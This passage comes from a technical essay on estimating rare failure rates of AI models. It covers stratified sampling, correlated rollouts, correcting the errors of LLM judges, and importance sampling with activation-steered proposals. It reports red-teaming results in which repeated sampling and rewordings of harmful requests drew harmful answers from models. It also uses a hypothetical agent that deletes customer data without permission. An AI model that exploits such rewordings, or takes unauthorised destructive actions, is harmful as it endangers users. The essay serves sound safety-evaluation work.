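Suppose a team samples a million rollouts from the same traffic, of which 10,000 are flagged. If it labels 1,800 flagged and 8,200 unflagged rollouts, each flagged failure has a weight of 5.6 and each unflagged failure a weight of 121. If the team finds 90 flagged failures and one unflagged failure, the estimate is 621 in a million, or 0.062%. Dividing the 91 failures by the 10,000 labels would give 0.91%, which is 15 times too high. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about plain averages over unevenly chosen test inputs. The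 first phase also adds error because the million rollouts are themselves a sample, but here that error is only about 4% of the rate.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of this kind that Pinterest has used every day for over a year to measure how often its users see content that breaks its rules. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times a risk score from Pinterest's safety models, plus a small constant so that low-scoring items can still be selected. A language model then labels the selected items. In three policy areas, violations were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples chosen by views alone.

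Finding more violations does not guarantee a better estimate, so Dobi and colleagues also ran a simulation with a known true rate. With 10,000 labels, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, equivalent to having roughly 3.4 times as many labels. Raising the score to the fourth power, which concentrates the sample on the riskiest items, made the interval 2.9 times wider than using the unmodified score. When they made the score much less accurate, the interval widened by 63%, but the bias stayed below 0.3% of the true rate.

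A language model can also serve as the cheap screen by rating every answer, with people checking a subset. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) works through a case with 500 answers in each of two strata. The squared correlation between the model's ratings and human ratings is 0.8 in the first stratum and 0.3 in the second. The cheapest design with the statistical power of a sample of 200 uses 33 human ratings in the first stratum and 61 in the second.

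### Learning where to put the labels

Neyman allocation requires the failure rate of each stratum, which is what the test is meant to measure. Testers usually get rough values from a pilot sample, but a pilot can miss rare failures entirely. In the example, a pilot of 500 unflagged rollouts would contain no failures 95% of the time. The estimated variance for that stratum would then be zero, and a tester who used it unadjusted would assign every remaining label to the flagged pool.

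Morikawa and colleagues found that after small pilots, such rules could produce errors more than ten times larger than those of better allocations. Their method keeps a posterior distribution for the variance of each stratum. Before each new label, it draws one variance per stratum from these posteriors and picks the stratum where, given the draws, a label would reduce the error most. A stratum with few labels has a wide posterior, so its drawn variance is sometimes high enough for the method to sample it again. On a dataset of online comments, the method came within about 8% of an allocation based on the true variances, and its mean squared error was 7–14% lower than with equal numbers of labels per stratum.

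Reusing the pilot's labels in the final estimate causes a subtler problem, because the same labels influence both the allocation and the result. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested a cautious version of pilot-based allocation on 19 question-answering systems. It had lower error than allocating by automatic scores alone for 17 of them, but its 95% intervals contained the true value only 88–94% of the time. On human preference data, it helped in one of eight setups.

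They recommend starting with strata based on scores and allocating labels in proportion to stratum size. That is sensible for the outcomes they studied, which were common. For rare failures, proportional allocation barely lowers the variance (by 4% in the screening example), so an unequal split is worth the extra risk if the low-risk stratum still gets most of the labels.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the pilot by using a smaller model to predict where the target model will perform poorly.

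1. The small model answers every test question ten times.
2. The method groups those answers by meaning and computes their semantic entropy, which is high when the answers disagree.
3. It sorts the questions into five strata by entropy. Questions on which all ten answers agree form their own stratum.
4. It allocates labels in proportion to N_h(√(q_h(1 − q_h)) + 0.75), where N_h is the number of questions in the stratum and q_h is the average share of the small model's answers that match its most common one.
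5. Graders label the target model's answers to the selected questions, and the stratified formula gives the estimate.

| Benchmark | Labels needed with random sampling | Labels needed with this method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (images and text) | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

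The average saving is 22.9%. In a separate test on MMLU-Redux, stratified sampling with proportional allocation cut the mean squared error by 9%, the full method cut it by 16%, and an allocation based on the true variances cut it by 17%. An older approach that weighted questions individually did no better than random sampling. If the small model was confident about a question that the target model found hard, that question was unlikely to be selected but received a very large weight when it was.

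These savings are far smaller than the fourfold gain in the screening example because wrong answers to exam questions are common, which makes the strata differ less. The method would also need retuning for rare failures. The constant 0.75 in step 4 protects against a misleading small model, but it also prevents any question from being more than 1.7 times as likely as another to get a label. With the same constant, only about 130 of the 10,000 labels in the screening example would go to the flagged pool.

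### Correlated rollouts

The formulas above assume that rollouts within a stratum are independent, but they may not be. Several answers to one prompt share that prompt's query risk. Turns of one conversation share a user, a topic and the model's earlier replies, so a mistake in the third turn can carry into the fourth. Prompts generated from one template may all succeed or fail together.

Statisticians call such groups clusters. If each cluster has m rollouts and ρ is the correlation between failures within a cluster, the variance of the estimated rate grows by the design effect:

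design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of rollouts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent rollouts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that even a modest correlation makes the design effect rise quickly with cluster size. With ρ = 0.1, it is 1.9 for clusters of 10 and 3.4 for clusters of 25. 2,000 turns from 100 conversations of equal length are equivalent to only about 300 independent turns if ρ is 0.3.

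For repeated answers to one prompt, ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, Var(p(x))/Var(F). In the painkiller example, it is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B. When failures are rare, ρ is almost exactly the chance that a prompt that failed will fail again if rerun, so a tester can estimate it by rerunning the prompts that failed.

Ignoring clusters can make a result look much more precise than it is. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, a design effect of about nine. On RACE-H, a reading test that asks fewer questions about each passage, the standard error rose by only 10%.

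Clustering also weakens the evidence from a sample with no failures, because correlated answers are more likely to all pass by luck. Suppose 1,000 prompts get 10 answers each and none fail. Treating the 10,000 answers as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03%. A beta-binomial model, which Kaur recommends for this purpose, lets query risk vary between prompts and gives a bound of 0.043% if ρ is 0.1 and 0.3% if ρ is 1. Because ρ can't be estimated from a sample with no failures, the only bound that holds for every ρ is three divided by the number of prompts.

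Published results do not always allow this calculation. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can estimate how many prompts are risky but not how often a user would see a harmful response. An expert attacker's attempts depend on each other even more strongly, because each is based on the last. Kaur argues that a hundred such attempts amount to a single trial, and that an independent repeat would have to start again with a different operator or random seed.

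### More prompts or more answers per prompt

With N prompts and m answers to each, the variance of the estimated average failure rate is

Var(p̂) = (1/N) × [Var(p(x)) + E[p(x)(1 − p(x))]/m]

More prompts reduce both terms, while more answers per prompt reduce only the second. N prompts are never worth more than N/ρ independent rollouts, however many answers a tester samples for each. The same limit applies when a tester asks an automatic judge about one output repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of an item from the same judge were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings on one benchmark.

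Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured the limit for coding in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems and found values of ρ between 0.59 and 0.95. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%.

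If new prompts are free and only answers cost anything, one answer per prompt is best, but good test prompts can be expensive to write. If a new prompt costs c_p and each answer, including its label, costs c_a, the best number of answers per prompt is

m* = √((1 − ρ)/ρ × c_p/c_a)

On the programming problems, sampling more than one answer per problem became worthwhile once a new problem cost about 3.5 times as much as an answer. Rare failures can have a much lower ρ. If the screen in the earlier example sorted prompts, with a query risk of 5% for every flagged prompt and 0.01% for every other prompt, ρ would be about 0.04. Five answers per prompt would then be best even if a prompt cost no more than an answer.

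Lowering the temperature reduces the randomness in the answers, but it also changes the model under test. Miller gives an example in which query risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Greedy decoding turns each risk into exactly 0 or 1, which triples the variance between prompts. If a single token determines whether an answer fails, a tester with access to the token probabilities can calculate the query risk from them without sampling.

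### Finding which prompts can fail

Finding which prompts can fail at all requires sampling each prompt repeatedly. The expected share of prompts that produce at least one failure in m answers is E[1 − (1 − p(x))^m], where p(x) is the query risk of prompt x. For one answer, this is the average failure rate. For 10,000 answers, it includes most prompts with a query risk above about one in 10,000.

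Angell and colleagues tested five models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. All five failed on far more requests with 10,000 sampled answers than with one greedy answer.

| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
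| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied under greedy decoding. With repeated sampling, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen at first, but to more requests beyond about 1,000 answers per request. Such a reversal occurs when one model has more prompts with a moderate risk of a harmful answer and the other has more with a tiny risk, though mistakes by the judge, which also accumulate over 10,000 answers, could contribute. Which model is safer therefore depends on how many times someone will ask. Every extra attempt helps a persistent attacker who can recognise a useful answer, while the average failure rate matters more for users who each ask once.

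The experiment sampled 3.13 million answers per model, but from only 313 requests. If ρ were 0.1, those answers would estimate the average failure rate on requests of this kind no more precisely than 3,130 independent answers would.

Sampling every prompt thousands of times is rarely practical, so Broadwater and Broadwater tested whether a small first sample can be used to choose which prompts to sample further. They sampled five answers per prompt, trained a classifier to predict failures from the prompts' wording and meaning, and used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. For Qwen 2.5 7B, 40.8% of the top-ranked tenth failed within 150 further answers, compared with 16.0% of all the ranked prompts. For Gemma 3n E4B, the figures were 7.1% and 3.8%. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed worked nearly as well. Because the top-ranked prompts are chosen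 for their higher risk of failure, their failure rate can't be used to estimate the overall rate without the weights described above.

### Different wordings of one request

The wording of a request can matter more than the number of answers sampled. Angell and colleagues used Grok-3 to write 25 harmless rewordings of a request, and estimated the query risk of each by sampling from an altered model and reweighting. Rewording often changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude.

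They then checked a subset of 100 requests by directly sampling 100 answers per wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording, and to 61% in the wording with the highest estimated risk. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Wording therefore adds another level of clustering. With N requests, w wordings of each and m answers to each wording, the variance of the estimate is

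Var(p̂) = (1/N) × [V_request + V_wording/w + V_answer/(w × m)]

where the three V terms are the variances between requests, between wordings of a request, and between answers to a wording. A tester who can afford 20 answers per request should use 20 wordings once each, since 20 answers to a single wording would leave the variance between wordings untouched.

The riskiest of 25 rewordings shows how risky a rewording can make a request, but estimating the average risk requires sampling wordings in proportion to how often users write them, or weighting the sample to correct for the difference. Grok-3 wrote these rewordings, and users may phrase their requests differently.

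## Errors by the judge that labels the outputs

The formulas so far assume that every label is correct. In practice a judge, usually another language model, labels most outputs, and its mistakes matter more as failures get rarer.

### How false alarms swamp rare failures

Two probabilities describe the accuracy of a yes-or-no judge. Sensitivity (Se) is the probability that the judge flags an output that really is a failure. Specificity (Sp) is the probability that it passes an output that is clean, so its false-positive rate is 1 − Sp. If the true failure rate is p, the share of outputs that the judge flags is, on average,

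observed rate = p × Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

The first term covers the real failures that the judge flags, and the second covers false alarms. Suppose one rollout in 10,000 fails, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million rollouts, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and about 1,000 of the 999,900 clean rollouts. The observed rate is 0.109%, about eleven times the true rate, and about 92% of the flags are false.

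| True failure rate | Observed rate | Observed rate ÷ true rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0 | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 1.9 | 53% |
| 0.01% | 0.109% | 11 | 92% |
| 0.0001% | 0.100% | 1,000 | 99.9% |

At a true failure rate of 1%, this judge's false positives and misses cancel out. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives this crossover point as the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive and miss rates. The judge overstates the failure rate when the true rate is below that point and understates it when the true rate is above.

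Sampling more rollouts doesn't help, because the number of false alarms grows in proportion. False alarms also make improvements harder to see. If a developer halves the true rate from 0.01% to 0.005%, the observed rate falls by only 4%, from 0.109% to 0.104%.

Two common checks can fail to reveal this problem. The first measures the judge's overall agreement with human labels. A program that never flags anything would agree with a perfect labeller more often than the judge in the example, on 99.99% of these rollouts compared with 99.9%. The second compares two estimates that rely on the same judge. Angell and colleagues checked a faster way of estimating query risk against 10,000 direct samples per request, but the same judge labelled both sets of outputs, so its false alarms would have raised both estimates.

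### Error rates of real judges

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured the errors of a judge that the research organisation FAR.AI used to decide whether jailbreaks had worked. The judge's three evaluators, which run on GPT-5.4-mini, score how fully an answer complies with the harmful request, how relevant it is, and how many of the expected harmful details it contains. The judge flags an answer only if all three scores reach their thresholds.

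Members of the team labelled 600 answers by hand. Two people independently labelled a fifth of them and mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Compared with the final human labels, the judge had a false-positive rate of 2.3% and missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks (33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity).

A false-positive rate of 2.3% matters little in that project, which looks for jailbreaks that succeed on at least 75% of requests. If the failure rate were 0.01%, the same false-positive rate would produce about 230 false alarms for every real failure.

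How the team chose the 600 answers also affects the error rates. Four hundred came from two models that jailbreaks often worked on, and the team balanced these between answers the judge had flagged and answers it had not. The other 200 were a random sample from two models that jailbreaks rarely worked on. The published percentages imply about 8 false alarms among 196 flagged answers and 58 missed jailbreaks among 404 unflagged ones. If the proportions within each group were the same in a larger collection where the judge flagged only 5% of answers, the false-positive rate would be about 0.25% and the miss rate about 74%. Error rates from a sample chosen by the judge's verdict therefore need the same weighting as any stratified estimate.

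Timm and colleagues did a second, blind review of every answer on which the judge and the human label disagreed. They did not re-review the answers on which the two agreed, so this step could raise the measured agreement but not lower it.

A judge's error rates measured on one set of outputs may not apply to another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) compared a group of automated judges with human labels on 859 answers. The judges missed 16.4% of the hazardous answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, they would flag 37.9% of answers from a model that never failed, and more from any other model. On the benchmark itself, they flagged only 11.1% of answers to plain requests and 18.7% of answers to jailbreaks, so the measured error rates cannot hold there. The labelled answers covered 15 harmful requests, while the benchmark has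 264.

The benchmark's top grade requires a violation rate of 0.1% or less. If the judges flag more than one clean answer in 1,000, a model that never fails would miss that grade.

### Correcting the observed rate

If the judge's error rates are available, a tester can solve the formula for p. The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

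p̂ = (observed rate − (1 − Sp)) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The numerator removes the false alarms. In the example, (0.109% − 0.1%)/0.899 gives the true rate of 0.01%.

This correction works because the example gives the judge's exact specificity. A real tester has to estimate it, for instance by running the judge on 1,000 outputs that people have judged clean. If the judge flags one of them, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. At the low end, nearly all the flags in the main sample are real and the corrected failure rate is about 0.12%. At the high end, the expected number of false alarms is five times the number of flags, so the formula returns a negative failure rate. The check is therefore compatible with any failure rate from zero to twelve times the true one.

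Lee and colleagues give a variance formula that includes this uncertainty. If q is the observed rate among n outputs, and the check contains m₀ clean outputs and m₁ failures, then

Var(p̂) ≈ [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Running the judge on more outputs shrinks only the first term. The third term is tiny when failures are rare, so the main uncertainty left is about the judge's specificity. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) find in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* that an error in the assumed false-positive rate biases their estimate (1 − p)/p times as much as an equal error in the assumed sensitivity, or about 10,000 times as much in the example.

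In the example, people would have to check about 12 million clean outputs to get a relative standard error of 10%. They could get the same precision without the judge by labelling a random sample of one million outputs. For rare failures, the correction saves human labels only if the judge's false-positive rate is lower than the failure rate.

The correction is more useful for common outcomes. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies it to a judge that decided whether comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. In a check of 164 pairs, the judge recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The analysis then recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times with randomly redrawn papers and error rates, so that the final interval included the uncertainty from the small check.

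A judge's error rates measured on one model's outputs may not hold for another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large mark biology answers from two models. The quantity Se + Sp − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. The correction divides by this quantity, so it magnifies any mismatch in error rates when the judge is weak. When failures are rare, a small mismatch can distort the estimate even if the judge is good. Suppose a new model fails as often as the old one, 0.01% of the time, but its writing style raises the judge's false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.12%. If the tester keeps using the old figure, the corrected failure rate will appear to triple to 0.03%.

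### Combining judge labels with human labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. The judge labels a large sample of N outputs, and both the judge and a person label a smaller random sample of n. With J for the judge's label and H for the human label (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise), the estimate is

p̂ = (average of J over the N outputs) + (average of H − J over the n outputs)

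The second average estimates the judge's net error and corrects for it, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, provided the two samples come from the same population. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased if the failure rate differs between the samples, whereas Rogan–Gladen needs only the judge's error rates to be the same in both. A version called PPI++ multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight λ, which is lower when the judge's labels track the human ones poorly.

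Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what such methods can save. With yes-or-no labels, no unbiased method that uses random samples can reduce the number of human labels by a factor of more than 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. In terms of the judge's error rates,

ρ² = (Se + Sp − 1)² p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

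The table applies this limit to the judge from the example and to one with a much lower false-positive rate. Both judges have a sensitivity of 90%.

| True failure rate | Largest saving, specificity 99.9% | Largest saving, specificity 99.9999% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3 times | 9.1 times |
| 1% | 5.2 times | 9.9 times |
| 0.1% | 1.7 times | 9.9 times |
| 0.01% | 1.1 times | 9.1 times |
| 0.0001% | none | 1.7 times |

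Prediction-powered inference therefore helps with rare failures if the false-positive rate is far below the failure rate. At a failure rate of 0.01%, the better judge could cut the number of human labels needed from a million to about 110,000, which is still a large number.

Dorner and colleagues also proved that the saving is at most twofold if the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model fails. If a model fails once in 10,000 rollouts, a larger saving would require a judge that is wrong less often than that. On two standard benchmarks, their estimates of the best possible saving stayed below twofold except when leading models judged a much weaker one.

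With few human labels, the method can do worse than its formula suggests. If people label 2,000 outputs and the failure rate is 0.01%, there is an 82% chance that none of the 2,000 is a failure. In the basic version, each of the judge's false alarms among these outputs lowers the estimate by 0.05 percentage points, five times the true failure rate. If none of the outputs is a failure, PPI++ would calculate no correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones, set λ to zero, and give a failure rate of zero with a standard error of zero.

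PPI++ can produce intervals that are too narrow even when the outcome is not rare. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on protein structure data, with predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the true labels. With 20 true labels, the usual intervals contained the correct value only 87% of the time. Using half the labels to set λ and the other half to produce the estimate gave wider and more reliable intervals.

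Shen and colleagues tried to get a more accurate estimate from a small sample of human labels by restricting the judge's error rates to plausible ranges. On a safety dataset, this cut the mean squared error by about 9%, or by more than 30% when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence. These gains are useful but far too small to make up for the missing labels in the rare-failure example.

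### Failures the judge misses

People can remove false alarms with much less work by rereading every flagged output. In the example, they would read about 1,090 flagged rollouts out of a million and find the 90 real failures. The resulting rate, 0.009%, estimates p × Se because it leaves out the failures the judge missed.

Estimating how many failures the judge missed requires labels on a sample of the outputs it didn't flag, as in two-phase sampling. If people read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged rollouts and find no failures, the rule of three still gives a 95% upper bound of one missed failure per 1,000 unflagged rollouts, or about 1,000 in the million. The judge's sensitivity could then be as low as 8%.

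Even a small check of unflagged outputs can reveal that a judge seriously underestimates the failure rate. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a judge based on GPT-4o-mini with human labels on 100 answers it had flagged as unsafe and 100 it had passed. Only one flagged answer was safe, but 13 of the passed answers were unsafe. The paper describes its reported rates of harm as mild underestimates, but the size of the error depends on how many answers the judge flags. If these proportions held, the true rate would be 56% when the judge flagged 50% of answers, and about 22%, more than double the reported rate, when it flagged 10%.

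Testers can also measure sensitivity by planting failures. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a design that inserts known faults into correct runs of medical agents and counts how many the judges detect. The design reports misses separately for the most dangerous faults, and tests whether a judge that sees only the final answer can detect a fault that leaves the answer unchanged. Testers can plant as many failures as they want, but the measured sensitivity applies to natural failures only if those failures are about as easy to spot as the planted ones.

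### Failures the judge cannot recognise

A capable model may fail in ways that its judge does not recognize. If a model writes code with a security hole that the judge would miss in its own code, the judge will probably pass the code. Running the same judge again won't help much, and neither will adding a second judge that misses the same kinds of errors.

Human labellers can have such gaps too. Those at FAR.AI were experts in attacking models but not in fields such as biology or chemistry. They checked whether an answer was specific and usable but did not directly assess its accuracy. A judge's sensitivity measured against human labels excludes any failure that the labellers missed.

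Training can make the problem worse if developers use the same judge to improve a model and to test it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, for example, used a GPT-4o-mini judge to help clean the training data and then to score the results. Suppose a model produces 100 failures per million rollouts and the judge detects 90 of them. Training then removes 80 of those 90 but none of the other 10. The judge now detects 10 of the remaining 20 failures, so its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 50%. A tester who still assumed 90% would estimate about 11 failures per million instead of 20.

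Some failures are simple enough to define that an ordinary program can check for them. In their study of code that compares secret tokens, Reichherzer and colleagues used a parser, a program that analyses the structure of code, and counted a failure when it found a plain comparison such as "expected == supplied". This avoids the need for a language model as judge, but a parser that looks only for plain comparisons would miss code that leaks the secret in another way.

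## Sampling from an altered model and reweighting

Even a perfect judge can't find failures that the sample doesn't contain. If a model fails on a prompt once in a million answers, direct sampling needs about three million answers for a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. Importance sampling reduces that number by drawing answers from a proposal model, an altered version of the target model that fails more often, and then reweighting them to correct for the alteration.

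The methods in this section estimate the query risk of one prompt at a time, so they reduce the error from sampling answers but not the error from the choice of prompts.

### The estimator and its weights

Let P(y | x) be the probability that the target model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y | x) the probability that the proposal model does. F(y) is 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 otherwise. The query risk is a sum over all possible answers, and multiplying and dividing each term by Q leaves it unchanged:

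p(x) = Σ P(y | x) F(y) = Σ Q(y | x) × [P(y | x)/Q(y | x)] × F(y)

The last expression is an average over answers drawn from the proposal model. A tester can therefore draw n answers from that model and compute

p̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ F(yᵢ), where wᵢ = P(yᵢ | x)/Q(yᵢ | x)

The ratio wᵢ is the importance weight. If the proposal model produces a particular failure a thousand times as often as the target model, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator applies the same principle by dividing each labelled failure by its probability of selection.

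Both models write one token at a time, so the weight is a product of ratios, one for each token:

w = ∏ P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)/Q(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_t₋₁)

To compute an answer's weight, the tester runs both models over the finished answer and records the probability each gives to every token. Small differences in these probabilities compound quickly. If the proposal model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% lower than the target model does, the answer's weight is about 28,500.

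The estimate is unbiased if the support condition holds, meaning that the proposal model gives a positive probability to every failing answer the target model can produce. A softmax satisfies this condition, but top-k or top-p sampling from the proposal model can violate it by removing tokens. The weights must also use the target model's probabilities under the decoding settings being studied.

### What makes a good proposal

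The ideal proposal is the target model restricted to its failures:

Q*(y | x) = P(y | x) F(y)/p(x)

Every draw from the ideal altered model would be a failure with a weight of exactly p(x), the query risk, so a single draw would give the right answer. Nobody can build this model directly, because its formula contains the unknown p(x). The practical aim is a model that fails often and produces the different failures in the same proportions as the target model.

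Yang and colleagues split the variance of the estimate into two parts that match these aims. If r is the proposal model's failure rate, then

Var(p̂) = (p²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

They call the first term event scarcity and the second weight dispersion. χ² is the variance of the weights among failing answers divided by the square of their mean, so it is zero if all failing answers have the same weight. Direct sampling is the special case in which r = p and χ² = 0.

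Suppose the true query risk is one in 10,000, and the proposal model fails on 10% of draws. If all failures have equal weights, each has a weight of 0.001. In 500 draws the tester finds about 50 failures, and the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 0.01%. The relative standard error is 13%. Direct sampling would need about 555,000 draws to be as precise.

The table shows how many direct draws 500 draws from other proposals would be worth at the same query risk.

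| Proposal's failure rate | χ² among failures | Equivalent direct draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (the target model itself) | 0 | 500 |
| 1% | 0 | 50,500 |
| 10% | 0 | 555,000 |
| 10% | 4 | 102,000 |
| 50% | 0 | 5 million |
| 50% | 100 | 25,000 |

A proposal that produces failures in half its samples can give a worse estimate than one that produces them in 1%, if the first proposal's weights are very uneven. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, warns that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an estimate with infinite variance. The variance can't be infinite when the vocabulary is finite, output length is limited and the support condition holds, but it can still be far larger than that of direct sampling.

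### Failures that the proposal rarely produces

Suppose the failure in the example is an agent losing a customer's data. The agent either runs a delete command without permission or overwrites the only copy during a routine clean-up, and the two are equally likely. The proposal model issues unauthorised delete commands in 10% of its runs but overwrites the only copy in one run in ten million.

A tester who draws 500 runs will find about 50 deletions and almost certainly no overwriting. Each deletion has a weight of 0.0005, so the estimate is 0.005%, half the true rate. The sample shows no sign of this error, because the weights are all equal and the calculated relative standard error is still 13%. The 95% interval runs from 0.0037% to 0.0063% and excludes the true rate.

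The estimator is still unbiased. About one in 20,000 batches of 500 runs would contain an overwriting run, whose weight of 500 would bring that batch's estimate to about 100%. These rare, absurd estimates make up the missing half of the average. With the overwriting runs included, χ² is about 250,000, and the proposal is roughly 250 times less efficient than direct sampling.

Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage, meaning that the proposal model gives some failing outputs too little probability compared with the target model. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, analyse what happens when the proposal is poor and the sample is too small to make up for it. Either the sample contains no failures, or the estimate settles near the probability of a smaller event contained in the event of interest, as with the deletions here.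 The sample variance can look reassuringly low throughout, because the outputs with huge weights have not appeared yet.

### Effective sample size and other checks

The usual check on importance weights is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size ranges from 1, when a single draw carries all the weight, to the number of draws, when all weights are equal. Ten failures with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one weighs 100 times as much as each of the others, the effective sample size falls to about 1.2. For a large sample, the effective sample size of the failures divided by their number approaches 1/(1 + χ²), which links it to the variance formula.

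A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but a high one is only weak evidence that the estimate is good. In the data-loss example, the 50 deletions have an effective sample size of 50, the highest possible. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) notes that the formula's derivation relies on assumptions that rarely hold. According to *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018), the formula can't assess how diverse a sample is, and it can give the maximum value even for many copies of the same draw. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (Mousavi and Elvira, 2026) makes a similar point about sampling from several proposals at once, where the value can be high even though the proposals all cover the same region.

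Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that the estimated variance is also unreliable as a stopping rule. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every target and proposal, at which the estimated variance will probably fall below that tolerance, even though some problems need far more draws. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated samples, but also give a counterexample to this check. In it, the proposal picks evenly among N items, while the target puts just over half its probability on one of them. Until the sample size approaches N, the largest weight's share is usually small and the estimate is usually half the true value.

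Their main result is that importance sampling needs roughly e^D draws if the logarithms of the weights don't vary too much. Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the actual proposal Q from the ideal proposal Q*, which is the average of log(Q*/Q) over answers drawn from Q*. In the first example, where the weights are equal, e^D is 10, and 10 draws yield one failure on average. For text, D is a sum of contributions from each token. If the contributions average 0.05 over 200 tokens, D is 10 and importance sampling needs about 22,000 draws. Doubling the length at the same average would square that number.

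A tester can limit the effect of under-coverage by drawing a share α of the answers from the target model and calculating the weights for the combined distribution. No weight can then exceed 1/α. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses this method, called a defensive mixture, to sample test inputs. With α = 0.1, the variance is at most about ten times that of direct sampling. But only about 50 of 500 answers would come from the target model, and more than 99% of such samples of 500 answers would still miss the overwriting.

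If the labels are correct, even a poor proposal gives a valid lower bound on the query risk. By Markov's inequality, an unbiased estimate that can't be negative exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, so dividing the estimate by 20 gives a 95% lower bound. In the data-loss example, an estimate of 0.005% gives a lower bound of 0.00025%. This method gives no matching upper bound, because the estimate could be missing any number of failures. Ruling out a high rate still requires direct sampling or good reason to believe that the proposal covers every important kind of failure.

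### Proposals made by activation steering

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate the query risks of harmful requests and their rewordings. They made their proposal models by activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it generates text without changing its parameters. They calculated the direction of the change from examples with and without the behaviour of interest, and a strength setting controls its size. Stronger steering makes failures more common but also makes the importance weights less even.

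Two further settings keep the proposal close to the target model. The first takes a weighted average of the steered and target models' next-token probabilities at every token, with the target model given a share α. Each token's ratio in the importance weight is then at most 1/α. This protects less than a defensive mixture of whole answers, because the ratios multiply across tokens. With α = 0.5, the weight of a 20-token answer could still reach about a million.

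The other setting switches back to the target model after a given number of tokens. Every later ratio then equals 1, so later tokens don't change the weight. If the switch comes after five tokens and α is 0.5, no weight can exceed 32, however long the answer is. The steered opening can still raise the failure rate, because every later token depends on it. However, this proposal may do little to increase failures that begin later, such as an answer that opens with a refusal and then provides the information.

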